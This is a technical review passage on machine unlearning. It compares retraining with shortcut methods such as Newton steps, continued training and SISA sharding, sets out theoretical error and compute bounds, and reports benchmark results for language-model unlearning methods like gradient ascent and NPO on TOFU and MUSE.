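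Regehr and colleagues compare their result with four other methods. The formulas below show the penalty each adds to the sampling error when δ = 0. The last three columns give each penalty as a multiple of the sampling error, for ε = 1 and a model with 100 weights trained on a million records.

| Method | Penalty | 0.1% deleted | 1% deleted | 10% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy in advance | d²m²/(ε²n²) | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
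| Newton step with noise | (m/n)² + d²m⁴/(ε²n⁴) | 1.01 | 200 | 1,010,000 |
| Continued training with noise | (m/n)² | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Retraining from scratch | (m/n)² | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Best possible | (m/n)² e^(−2ε/(d+2)) | 0.98 | 98 | 9,800 |

The multiples all omit constants, so they show how the methods scale but do not predict a real model's error. The largest exceed any error a bounded model could make, so in those cases the guarantee no longer limits the error.

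The formula for the Newton step has one term for the missing data and another for the noise. The noise term is larger when the forget fraction exceeds ε/d, which is 1% in this example. Below that level, the Newton step is about as accurate as retraining. Above it, the noise term grows with the fourth power of the request's size, so a request ten times as large adds 10,000 times as much error. The power is four because the residual from a single correction grows quadratically with the size of the request, and the excess risk depends on the square of the distance from the best weights. With a positive δ, Gaussian noise replaces d² in this term with d log(1/δ), which moves the crossover to a larger fraction but doesn't change the fourth power.

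The row for continued training describes the method of Allouah and colleagues. Regehr and colleagues found a mistake in the original proof of its accuracy. The proof treated the slope of the expected loss on new data as zero at the weights that best fit the retain set, but those weights minimise only the loss on the retain set. A corrected proof gives the same error as retraining, and Allouah and colleagues have since corrected their paper, changing only numerical constants.

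### How the best method works

The optimal method mixes two extreme responses to a deletion request. The company could ignore the request and keep the model trained on all the data, which is accurate but unlearns nothing. Or it could retrain without the deleted records, which unlearns perfectly but loses the information in them.

Regehr and colleagues first compute both the full-data model and the retrained model. They draw a small ball around the full-data model in the space of possible weights. They then draw a second ball around the retrained model, wide enough to contain every full-data model that could have led to this retain set. The method releases a random point from the small ball with high probability, and otherwise a random point from the wide one.

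The guarantee compares this with what the method does when the deleted records were never in the training data. In that case it usually releases a point from a small ball around the retrained model, and occasionally one from the same wide ball. Both procedures can therefore produce a model close to the full-data one. The method sets the probabilities so that unlearning does this exactly e^ε times as often, the most the definition allows.

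The number of weights, d, matters because a ball with twice the radius has 2^d times the volume, or about 10³⁰ times for d = 100. The small probability assigned to the wide ball is therefore spread so thinly that almost none of it falls near the full-data model, and ε has to grow in proportion to d to compensate. With 100 weights, halving the penalty requires ε of about 35. At that level, the unlearned model could be more than 10¹⁵ times as likely as the retrained one to have some telltale feature, which is no protection in practice. Only a model with a few weights could gain much at an ordinary value of ε.

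When ε is large enough to help, the method is more accurate than retraining because the weak guarantee lets it stay close to the model trained with the deleted records and keep some of their influence.

The rate also depends on how utility is defined. Regehr and colleagues require the method to be accurate both after a deletion request and when it trains on the smaller dataset with no request. Earlier papers required accuracy only after a request. Under that weaker rule, a method can meet the privacy condition by adding noise to the comparison model trained without the deleted records, and the exponent improves slightly, from 2ε/(d+2) to 2ε/d. The researchers consider this contrary to the spirit of unlearning.

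### Why no method can do better

The proof of the lower bound uses a simple problem, estimating the average of a set of vectors. Suppose about 20,000 of a million records equal some vector v of length 1, and the rest are zero. The true average is 0.02v. A request to delete 100,000 records can remove every copy of v, leaving only zeros, whatever v was.

A company that retrains will estimate the average as zero, with a squared error of 0.02², or 0.0004, which is 400 times the sampling error. The formula gives 10,000 times because it leaves out a constant. A method that also used the forget set, which is full of copies of v, could estimate the average correctly, but its output would then reveal what the deleted records contained. The unlearning condition rules this out by requiring the output to resemble what the method would have produced from the zeros alone.

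That output on the zeros has to serve for every possible v. The number of clearly different directions grows exponentially with d, and the probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, so the output can place substantial probability near only a few of the right answers. Since unlearning can multiply each probability by at most e^ε, the method cannot be accurate for every v unless ε is at least of order d. Allowing a positive δ of up to 0.2 does not help, whereas in differential privacy a small δ often improves accuracy considerably.

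### Retraining pays the penalty too

Retraining removes all influence of the deleted data, yet its guaranteed error still includes the full (m/n)² term. The penalty therefore comes from losing the data, and it appears when a company removes informative records, whatever method it uses. Regehr and colleagues show that, for any ε up to about the number of weights, no unlearning method can guarantee a much lower error than retraining does.

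A drop in accuracy after a large deletion request is therefore weak evidence that a shortcut has failed. The loss due to the shortcut itself is the difference between its row in the table and the row for retraining. Continued training adds no loss of this order, the Newton step adds a substantial loss once the forget fraction passes ε/d, and differential privacy adds a factor of (d/ε)² at every size.

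### Random deletions cost much less

The penalty is also calculated for a request that contains the worst possible records. If a company deletes records at random, the retain set is a smaller random sample, and the error from retraining on it grows only like 1/(n − m). Allouah and colleagues prove a bound of this form for any retain set drawn independently of the forget set.

Randomly deleting 10% of a million records raises the sampling error by about 11%, and deleting half doubles it. In the worst case, deleting 10% adds a penalty 10,000 times the sampling error.

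Actual requests probably fall between these extremes. Allouah and colleagues note that deletion requests are often not random. If most of them come from one kind of customer, the remaining data will misrepresent that group, and retraining cannot correct this.

The gap between random and worst-case requests also appears under other definitions of unlearning. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, consider an attacker who can see only what the company still stores after a deletion. Their method for linear classifiers selects a small core set from the full training set, keeping examples unlike those it has already kept, and trains on that core set. The company discards the rest. Deleting an example outside the core set then requires no change to the model, because neither the model nor the stored data depends on it.

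Only deletions from the core set count towards the limit beyond which accuracy may suffer. If the core set is 1% of the training data, a random request for 10,000 deletions includes about 100 core examples, but a worst-case request could consist entirely of them. Lu and colleagues calculate how many random deletions the company can accept while keeping the chance of exceeding the core-set limit below some level c. This number is c times the core-set limit, divided by the core set's share of the training data. With c = 10% and a 1% core set, the company can accept ten times as many random deletions as worst-case ones.

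However, this method gives a weaker guarantee. A company that retrained from scratch would replace the deleted core examples with others from the remaining data, while this method continues with only the core examples that are left. The resulting model can differ greatly from the retrained one, so the method does not count as unlearning under the usual definition.

### Unlearning without the retain set

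The results for retraining and continued training assume that the company still has the retain set. It may have deleted that data to save space or comply with the law. Several popular methods for language models also use only the trained model and the forget set. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) examines when such forget-only unlearning is possible.

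Different training sets can produce the same model. For example, a classifier might label every value at or above a threshold as positive, and set the threshold at the lowest positive example in its training data. If two training sets both have 10 as their lowest positive example, both give a threshold of 10, even if the next lowest is 11 in one and 50 in the other. After the example at 10 is deleted, retraining gives a threshold of 11 for the first set and 50 for the second. A forget-only method receives the same inputs in both cases, so it has to give the same answer, or the same random distribution of answers, and cannot match retraining in both.

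The two right answers can be arbitrarily far apart for some models, such as the hard-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes. Radić and colleagues prove that no forget-only method with useful accuracy can give this model a single finite ε that holds for all datasets, even when each request contains only one example. Forget-only unlearning can therefore fail at any forget fraction.

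A company can avoid the problem by storing extra information in the model during training, but larger deletion requests require more of it. In the threshold example, a request might delete the m lowest positive examples, so the model has to keep track of what comes after each of them. Suppose there are N possible values and n training examples, with n at least 2m. Radić and colleagues construct a distribution of training sets for which the model must store on the order of m log(N/n) bits of information about its data, while the ordinary threshold stores only log(N/n). If there are 1,024 times as many possible values as training examples, the ordinary model stores 10 bits. Supporting perfect unlearning of 1,000 examples takes at least 10,000 bits, and 100,000 examples take at least a million. Weaker unlearning guarantees require less storage.

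The same obstacle appears in ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Radić and colleagues construct datasets for which all the fitted weights are zero, so the weights reveal nothing about which dataset the company used. To support deleting even one example, the model would have to hold information proportional to the number of training examples. This is consistent with the success of the Newton step in least squares, because that step also needs the Hessian. Sekhari and colleagues' version keeps the Hessian after training, which supplies the information the weights lack.

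These lower bounds apply only to forget-only methods that must handle any dataset and any request. A forget-only method may still succeed on a particular request if the model happens to retain enough about its training data.

### What the convexity assumptions leave out

Regehr and colleagues assume that each example's loss is strongly convex, with bounded gradient and curvature. They also assume that the retain set remains a constant fraction of the training set, so the formula does not cover requests to delete nearly all the data. Their upper and lower bounds on the best possible error differ by a factor equal to the ratio of the loss's greatest curvature to its least, which can be large in badly scaled problems. For estimating an average, the two bounds match up to constant factors.

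Deep networks do not meet these conditions, and Regehr and colleagues leave non-convex models as an open problem. The privacy guarantee from Allouah and colleagues covers some non-convex problems, such as principal component analysis, because it requires only a single best set of weights for each retain set and an optimiser that can get close to it. Their accuracy guarantee on new data still assumes strong convexity. Two training runs of a deep network may end with very different weights even on identical data, so the distance between two sets of weights does not measure the influence of the deleted records.

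The argument behind the lower bound may apply to deep networks better than the formulas do. As with the cat photographs, a network that has unlearned every example of a pattern should no longer recognize it, unless it can infer that pattern from the remaining data. The convex theory cannot predict how often such inference succeeds in deep networks, or how quickly their accuracy falls as the forget fraction grows.

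## At what point does retraining cost less than a shortcut?

Retraining removes all of the forget set's influence, so a company has a reason to use a shortcut only while the shortcut takes less computation. "Harder" here means that it takes more computation to get equally close to the retrained model. The computation needed for retraining barely changes with the size of the request, but many shortcuts need more as the request grows, approaching the amount needed for retraining. This increase depends on the forget fraction for some shortcuts, and on the number of records or how unusual they are for others.

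### Continuing from the old model

The continued-training method of Allouah and colleagues takes longer for larger requests, because they move the optimum further. For strongly convex losses in which no example's gradient is larger than R, the running time is at most of order

nd · log(1 + (d/(αε)) · (Rm/n)²),

where n is the number of training examples, m the size of the forget set, d the number of weights and α the permitted excess risk. The ε comes from a slightly different definition of unlearning, but a smaller value still means stronger protection. Retraining from weights at a distance D from the optimum takes time of order

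nd · log((d/(αε)) · D²).

One pass over the data takes about nd operations, because it computes a gradient with d components for each of n examples. The logarithm comes from the number of passes. Each pass of gradient descent shrinks the remaining distance to the optimum by at least a fixed factor, so the number of passes depends on the starting distance relative to the required precision. Starting from the old model reduces the number of passes, but it saves fewer as the deletion request grows.

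Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, α is 0.01 and ε is 1, so d/(αε) is 100,000. If R and D are both 1, the logarithm for retraining is 11.5. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises it to 16.1. The table compares retraining with continued training at both values of ε.

| Forget fraction | Logarithm, ε = 1 | Saving over retraining | Logarithm, ε = 0.01 | Saving over retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.095 | 121-fold | 2.4 | 6.7-fold |
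| 1% | 2.4 | 4.8-fold | 6.9 | 2.3-fold |
| 10% | 6.9 | 1.7-fold | 11.5 | 1.4-fold |

With ε = 1, the old weights are already within the required precision after a request to forget 0.1% of the data, so almost the only step left is to add noise. After a request to forget 10%, the squared distance to the optimum still has to shrink 1,000-fold, compared with 100,000-fold for retraining. Stricter protection reduces the advantage of starting from the old weights because both methods have to get closer to the optimum, so the head start is a smaller share of the required reduction.

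These formulas ignore constants, so they show how the saving shrinks but not the forget-set size at which a company would break even. A 1.7-fold saving could easily disappear in practice. The formula also assumes the worst forget set of each size. If the optimum moves in proportion to √m for random deletions, as in the linear models above, then randomly deleting 10,000 of 100,000 records moves it about as far as the worst 100 deletions would. The saving would then be closer to the one in the first row of the table than to the one in the last.

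*When to Forget?* (Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether any gradient method could do better. It compared how many steps the best unlearning method and the best retraining method need, each on the strongly convex loss that is hardest for it. Each step uses one random example, and the unlearning method has no access to the forget set.

If the company accepts weak protection or a fairly large error, it only needs to add noise to the old weights. If its requirements are strict enough, no method of this kind does asymptotically better than retraining. In between, unlearning saves computation, but the upper bound on the computation it needs, as a share of retraining's, grows with the square of the forget fraction. A request ten times as large therefore raises that bound by a factor of 100.

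Allouah and colleagues assume that every step uses the whole retain set, so their formula gives continued training some advantage even under strict requirements. When steps use single examples, a head start helps less, because any run has to average out the noise in those steps over many examples to reach high precision. Van Waerebeke and colleagues note that methods with access to the forget set might be more efficient.

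### Retraining only part of the model

Bourtoule and colleagues developed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). It is an exact method that retrains only the sub-models affected by a deletion. SISA divides the training data at random into S shards and trains one sub-model on each, and the sub-models vote on every prediction. In an example from cleverhans' *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020), a company with a million records in ten shards deletes one record by retraining on the 99,999 left in that shard, instead of the 999,999 left in the full dataset.

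The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate in a batch. A random request misses any particular shard with probability 1 − 1/S, so K independent requests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected number of shards that need retraining is therefore

S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K).

With sharded training, the amount of retraining depends on the number of deletion requests, not the fraction of the data they remove. If there are 20 shards, one request affects one shard, and on average five affect about 4.5, 20 affect about 12.8 and 60 affect about 19.1. Sixty requests are 0.06% of 100,000 records and 0.00006% of 100 million, but in both cases the company has to retrain about 95% of its model.

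Bourtoule and colleagues found a speed-up only when there were fewer than about three unlearning requests per shard. In their experiments with 20 shards, that limit was about 0.075% of the data, but the percentage would be lower for a larger dataset with the same number of shards.

The company can save more time by dividing each shard into slices. It trains on one slice, then adds the others one at a time, storing a copy of the model before each addition. After a deletion, it restarts from the last copy saved before the model trained on the deleted record. For a single request, this makes retraining at most 1.5 times as fast on average. For a batch, the company has to restart from the earliest affected slice, so the gain soon disappears. With 20 shards, slicing helped only for requests below 0.003% of the data.

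By this count, SISA never retrains on more examples than full retraining does. However, the company loses accuracy from the start, because each model is trained on less data. On simple tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a model trained without sharding had the correct label among its top five guesses 92.87% of the time. Sharding lowered this figure by about 16 points on average when the models' votes were counted, and by about 12 points when their probabilities were averaged instead.

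Accuracy fell much less when the models started from a network already trained on public data. With ten shards, top-1 accuracy fell by about four points on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. This pretraining only helps if nobody can ask for the public data to be deleted.

Bourtoule and colleagues argue that the narrow range is still useful, because a study of actual requests under the right to be forgotten suggests that they cover only about one in a million records. But for a company with 100 million records, that is 100 requests, which would affect nearly all of its 20 shards if handled together. A company of that size could probably use more shards without losing much accuracy, since each would still contain plenty of data.

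Requests that are not spread randomly across shards can require less retraining. If all 60 came from one shard, the company would retrain only one model. Bourtoule and colleagues tested a version that groups people by how likely they are to request deletion, using three hypothetical countries with different request rates. It reduced the number of examples to retrain on, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. The company also has to predict the request rates before it trains.

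Sharding may not be worthwhile for small datasets. *Privacy Preservation through Practical Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested SISA on training sets of 10, 100 and 1,000 examples and found that it cost more on average than retraining the whole model. Bourtoule and colleagues' formula counts only the examples to retrain on, so it omits any fixed overhead from running several models, which matters more when there is little data. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) recommends retraining in many cases where both the model and the dataset are small.

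### When the removal budget runs out

The time needed for a Newton step depends mainly on the number of weights. Allouah and colleagues put it at order nd² + d^2.38, including the time to compute the Hessian. For the 1,000-weight model above, the nd² term alone is nearly 90 times the time needed to retrain by gradient descent, again ignoring constants. A company that computes the Hessian in advance can make each later deletion much faster, but it should still count the time spent on that preparation. Otherwise, as Allouah and colleagues illustrate, even an absurd method that trains a model on every possible subset of the data beforehand would appear to handle any request instantly.

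A certified method can also exhaust its removal budget, and the company then has to retrain on top of the work it has already done on the shortcut. *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (2021) describes a similar arrangement, in which the model is tested after each update and retrained from scratch if it fails. The average computation per deletion depends mostly on how many requests the company can handle between retrainings.

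*Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2021) measured this interval for Guo and colleagues' method, which uses an influence function for the correction. For a classifier that tells 3s from 8s, the company could delete 132 ordinary images, one at a time, before it had to retrain, or about 1% of the roughly 12,000 training images of those digits. With the same amount of noise, a stronger penalty on large weights raised the interval to 1,640 deletions but lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 92.6%.

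Someone who wants to waste the company's computing time can make the interval much shorter. Marchant and colleagues designed a slow-down attack in which the attacker controls some of the users whose data the company trains on. The attacker alters these users' images so that deleting them will shift the model as much as possible, then requests the deletions. The changes are small enough to escape notice in an occasional manual check.

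In the test with 3s and 8s, the attack reduced the interval between full retrainings from 132 requests to about eight. An influence function update takes about a thousandth as long as retraining, so the average time per deletion rises from about 0.9% of the time for a full retraining to about 11%. On four datasets, the attack shortened the interval by 67% to 94%. It worked about as well when the attacker had only similar data instead of the company's training set.

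The attack hardly affected the model's accuracy before any deletions, so the company might not notice a problem until deletion requests arrived. The company could try to screen out records that strongly influence the model, but Marchant and colleagues point out that some genuine records do too.

### Why one unusual record can be expensive

Even without an attacker, a single record can make unlearning slower than retraining. Suppose 1,000 customers spend about €100 each, and a model predicts their average spending. If someone enters one customer's spending as €10 million by mistake, the average rises to about €10,100. Deleting that record brings the correct prediction back to about €100. Retraining from zero starts about €100 away from that value, while unlearning from the old model starts about €10,000 away. A company could recalculate a simple average exactly, but a model trained by gradient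 descent has to cover the distance step by step.

Allouah and colleagues prove that one record can move the optimum by any distance if nothing limits the size of its gradient. Their bound for continued training therefore assumes a limit R, but R may have to be very large in practice. Ordinary least-squares regression has no such limit, because the gradient keeps growing with the size of the error.

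*On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) argues that unlearning takes little computation if the unlearned model still predicts the deleted records well, because the old and new optima are then close together. A large batch of typical records can therefore take less computation to remove than one very unusual record.

Allouah and colleagues' answer is to make the original training less sensitive to outliers. An ordinary training step averages the gradients of all the examples. Their robust version discards the m largest and m smallest values for each weight and averages the rest, so a few extreme records cannot pull the model far away. The time needed for unlearning is then at most of order

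nd · log(1 + (d/(αε)) · (m/n) · E),

where E is the average squared size of the retained examples' gradients at their own optimum. E is small when the model fits the retained data well, and it does not depend on the deleted records. The guarantee covers forget sets of up to a third of the data, or less for some losses.

This protection can make ordinary requests require more computation, because the forget fraction is no longer squared. With the table's numbers and E = 1, the saving for a request of 0.1% falls from 121-fold to about 2.5-fold. With E = 0.001, it stays at 121-fold. The company also has to choose how many values to discard before it knows what people will ask it to delete.

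Allouah and colleagues compared unlearning after ordinary and robust training, using a linear regression with 1,000 artificial examples. They added 1,000 to the label of every example in the forget set, which contained one example, 10% of the data or 45% of the data. Unlearning took up to ten times as long after ordinary training as after robust training. The results were similar on a California house-price dataset with about 16,500 training examples. On that dataset, unlearning slowed down as the forget fraction grew, but less so after robust training. The changed labels in the artificial data were far outside the normal range, so robust training's advantage would probably be smaller for typical deletion requests.

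### Deep networks

SISA works for deep networks, and its savings also end at about three requests per shard for them. The bounds for continued training assume strong convexity, so they do not establish when its savings would end for a deep network.

*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) develops a certified form of continued training that does not need convexity. The company returns to a copy of the model saved K steps before the end of training, trains it for K steps on the retain set, and adds noise. The noise needed is proportional to m/n and falls as K increases. If K equals T, the total number of training steps, the method is full retraining and needs no noise. A company that receives a larger request must therefore add more noise, rewind further or accept a weaker guarantee.

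In the worst case, rewinding part of the way helps very little. Suppose that training took 100 steps, each with a step size of 0.1/L, where L is the limit on how quickly the gradient can change. Suppose also that the company adds just enough noise to cover a request for 1% of the data without rewinding. To cover a request for 10% with the same noise, it must repeat 99 of the 100 steps by Mu and Klabjan's formula, because small differences between two training runs can grow exponentially in a non-convex model. Training runs of real networks may diverge much more slowly.

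In their experiments, they kept the noise fixed and varied how far back they rewound training. In one, they trained a network to classify photographs of 100 celebrities by gender and then removed a few people's photographs. They scored the network on new photographs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.948 when they repeated less than 10% of training and 0.953 when they repeated 74%. A network retrained without noise scored 0.984. The extra computation made little difference to the score, and the added noise probably accounts for much of the remaining gap between these networks and the one retrained without noise.

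Rewinding further seemed to help with privacy, though not steadily. On the same scale, a standard membership inference attack scored 0.56 after the shortest rewind, 0.52 after a rewind of just over a third, and 0.53 after the longest, compared with 0.50 for the retrained network. Mu and Klabjan removed only 1% to 2% of the data in these tests, so they measured the benefit of extra computation for a small request. They did not measure how much more computation a large request would need.

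Methods without a guarantee can run for a fixed time whatever the size of the request, so they need never take longer than retraining. With a larger request, they may instead leave more of the forgotten data's influence in the model or reduce its accuracy. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026), for example, removes people with unreliable data from models that recognise how engaged someone is. Its update uses a small fraction of the compute needed for retraining and achieves much of the improvement in accuracy that retraining does. Removing three people worked best of the sizes tested, and removing more did not bring a proportionate gain.

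## What happens in language models when the forget set grows?

Most unlearning methods for language models continue training for a set time and then stop, with no guarantee that the result is close to a model retrained without the forget set. A larger request can therefore leave more of the forget set's influence in the model or cause a greater loss of utility. Tests in 2024 found mainly a loss of utility. Newer results are more mixed, partly because many methods barely forget anything when the request is small.

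### Gradient ascent

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its training loss on a piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that text. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that lowers this loss. Gradient ascent computes the same direction for a batch of examples from the forget set and moves the weights the opposite way, so the model gives those examples a lower probability.

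Unlike ordinary training, which cannot push the loss below zero, gradient ascent has no natural end because the loss can rise forever. Each halving of an answer's probability adds 0.69 to the loss, whether from 50% to 25% or from one in a million to one in two million.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows how this affects the updates in a simple classifier. The update for each example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. Ordinary training moves p toward 1, so the updates shrink, while gradient ascent moves p toward 0, so they grow. The factor 1 − p is 0.1 when p is 90% and 0.99 when p is 1%. An example the model has already forgotten therefore changes the weights more than one it still remembers.

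The retrained model would still give the forgotten answers some probability, since it can guess or infer part of them. Gradient ascent may move the model towards that level at first, but it then keeps lowering the probability. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the model briefly became more like the retrained one before its utility dropped to zero and it began to write gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse.

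### Why more data means more updates

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built TOFU, the usual benchmark for these methods, from the biographies of 200 invented authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each author. Because the authors do not exist, a model can only have learned about them from this dataset. The researchers fine-tune an existing language model (train it a little further) on all 4,000 pairs. An unlearning method then has to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. The retrained model is the original language model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

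TOFU tests utility with questions about the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. For each group, it measures the probability the model gives the correct answer, the overlap between the model's own answer and the correct one, and how probable correct answers are relative to incorrect ones. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so it is close to zero if any of them is.

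The benchmark's rules allow computation to grow in proportion to the forget set. Maini and colleagues make five passes over the forget set in batches of 32 questions, which takes about 6 updates for a 1% request, 31 for 5% and 63 for 10%. A method with no natural stopping point therefore runs ten times as long on the largest request as on the smallest.

When Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the 1% request, the model was most like the retrained one after the sixth update and then quickly got worse. A larger forget set may need more than six updates, but they found no clear pattern that a company could use to decide when to stop.

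More updates would do less harm if the forgotten examples had nothing in common. Zhang and colleagues assume almost exactly that in their analysis of logistic regression. Their formulas imply that, with a fixed batch size, how far each example's prediction drifts depends on the number of passes, not on how many other examples are in the forget set. But answers about 20 authors share sentence patterns and common words, so an update that makes one answer less likely can also make ordinary English less likely.

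Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, try to avoid this damage by penalising some words more than others. A name such as "Carmen" carries information the model should forget, while "the" is needed everywhere. Their method penalises a token more when the model's prediction of it is uncertain, because the model usually predicts grammatical words confidently. On TOFU, this method was better than six other weighting schemes at picking out the words that carried the answer.

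### Adding a penalty for damage

Gradient difference, another of the methods that Maini and colleagues tested, adds ordinary training on the retain set. It minimises

−(loss on the forget set) + (loss on the retain set).

For each forgotten example, it also draws one random example from the retain set, so the computation stays proportional to the number of examples to be forgotten. The second term counteracts updates that make the model worse on retained data. A related method penalises any change in the model's predictions on retained data, instead of training on the correct answers.

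Neither penalty puts a lower bound on the first term, so training can always lower the total further by making a forgotten answer less likely, as long as this does little damage to the retained examples in the batch. Each penalty also protects only what those examples cover.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues developed, changes the forgetting term itself. It adapts a method for training models on human preferences between pairs of answers, but uses only the rejected answer. Its loss for each forgotten example is

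(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where p is the model's current probability for the forgotten answer, p₀ is the probability before unlearning, and β is a setting. As p falls towards zero, this loss also falls towards zero and can go no lower. The resulting update is the gradient ascent update multiplied by

2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β).

This weight is 1 at the start, when p equals p₀, and shrinks as the model forgets the answer. With β = 0.1, it is 0.67 once the answer is a thousand times less likely than at the start, and 0.18 once it is ten billion times less likely. For a 50-token answer, that ten-billion-fold drop requires only a 37% drop in each token's probability. As β approaches zero, the weight stays close to 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

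Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their logistic-regression model, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their original values in proportion to the number of updates, while NPO moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Ten times as many updates move the weights ten times as far under gradient ascent, but under NPO each tenfold increase eventually adds only a roughly constant distance. NPO therefore still doesn't stop on its own, but running it too long does less harm.

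Slower drift can also mean weaker forgetting. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that on TOFU, gradient ascent removed the targeted data more strongly than NPO.

### Tests in 2024

Maini and colleagues tested gradient ascent, gradient difference and two other methods on Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5. When they removed 1% of the authors, utility hardly changed, but a statistical test easily distinguished the unlearned models from the retrained ones. When they removed 5% or 10%, all four methods severely reduced utility. Some models wrote gibberish after only two passes over the forget set. One answer about an author's career ended with "running" repeated three times. In *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), older methods also produced mostly nonsensical answers to questions about the forgotten authors at 5% and 10%.

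NPO did better. Zhang and colleagues combined it with training on the retain set and counted a forget quality score above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. This score is a p-value, so it also depends on how many questions the test uses. With a 10% forget set, the combination was the only method that exceeded 0.05 while keeping most of the model's utility.

They also report that NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when forgetting half of TOFU or more, though it did so only after a change of settings. With equal weight on forgetting and retaining, NPO passed the test at 20% and 30% but scored only about 0.001 at 50%. It passed at 50% after the researchers multiplied the retain term's weight by 5, and at 90% after they multiplied it by 12, with utility staying above 0.55 in both cases. At 10%, however, increasing this weight from 2 to 5 made forget quality worse.

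A larger request therefore needed a different balance, which the researchers found by trying several. A company would find this harder, because calculating forget quality requires a retrained model, and a company that had one would not need to unlearn.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) built the *MUSE* benchmark from real text instead of invented biographies. One part covers the Harry Potter books. The other consists of BBC news articles published after the tested model's release, with 0.8 million tokens to forget and 1.6 million to retain, so the forget fraction is already a third. The researchers measure utility by asking the model questions about the retained articles and comparing its answers with the correct ones.

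Even with the original forget set, most methods severely reduced the model's utility. The retrained model scored 55.0 for utility, while gradient ascent and NPO both scored zero without a retain penalty. Adding ordinary training on the retain set raised gradient ascent to 27.3 and NPO to 40.5. Adding a penalty on changed predictions instead raised them to 44.8 and 45.4, but a membership inference attack could then identify the forgotten articles almost as easily as before unlearning.

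Lee and colleagues then added articles to the forget set until it reached 3.3 million tokens, and measured the model's utility at four sizes. Utility fell as the forget set grew. If the retain set stayed at 1.6 million tokens, the forget set's share of the two combined rose from one-third to about two-thirds.

Their stopping rule may have contributed to this decline. They checked utility after each pass over the forget set and stopped once it fell below the retrained model's level, or after ten passes. One pass over 3.3 million tokens takes about four times as many updates as one over 0.8 million, so a method that reduced utility early could reduce it much further before the first check.

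A later test on the same news benchmark, using a single forget-set size, did not produce this collapse. *Cascade* (Yu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a retain score of 0.318 for gradient ascent and 0.311 for the retrained model. However, gradient ascent avoided the damage by forgetting less. Its overlap score with the text it was meant to forget was 0.434, compared with 0.184 for the retrained model. Testing whether size itself makes a difference requires running the same methods at several sizes and measuring both forgetting and utility each time.

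### Ten methods at three sizes

Yu and colleagues ran ten methods on five language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, removing 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors in TOFU. For each model, they kept the data preparation, metrics and evaluation the same across the three sizes. One of their metrics is the probability that the model assigns to the forgotten answers. Unlike forget quality, this probability is not a p-value, so it does not automatically get worse when the test has more questions.

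The table shows their results for Llama-3.2-3B. SimNPO is a version of NPO that does not compare the model with its original state. PDU adjusts the retain penalty during training to keep damage within a limit, and RMU pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction when it processes text it should forget. UNDIAL shifts probability from the answer to be forgotten to other likely ones, while AltPO trains the model to prefer a substitute answer. WAGLE selects which weights to change. Cascade, the researchers' own method, acts on both the internal activations and the output.

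| Method | Answer probability, 1% | 5% | 10% | Utility, 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Retrained model | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Gradient difference | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
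| SimNPO | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| PDU | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| RMU | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| UNDIAL | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| AltPO | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| WAGLE | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Cascade | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

For most methods, forgetting 10% of the training data rather than 1% left less of the forgotten answers in the model. Across all five models, the answer probability was lower at 10% in 40 of the 50 combinations of method and model. The goal is to match the retrained model, so a lower probability is not always better. Gradient difference went too far at 10%, with a probability of 0.06 compared with 0.12 for the retrained model. But the gap from the retrained model narrowed in 39 of the 50 combinations. On Llama-3.2-3B, a separate measure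 of how easily the answers could be extracted fell for eight of the ten methods.

Utility, by contrast, was lower at 10% than at 1% in 33 of the 50 combinations, though many of the differences were tiny. On Llama-3.2-3B, utility fell by 0.09 to 0.14 for gradient difference, NPO, PDU and WAGLE. On Qwen3-4B, no method's utility changed by more than 0.02.

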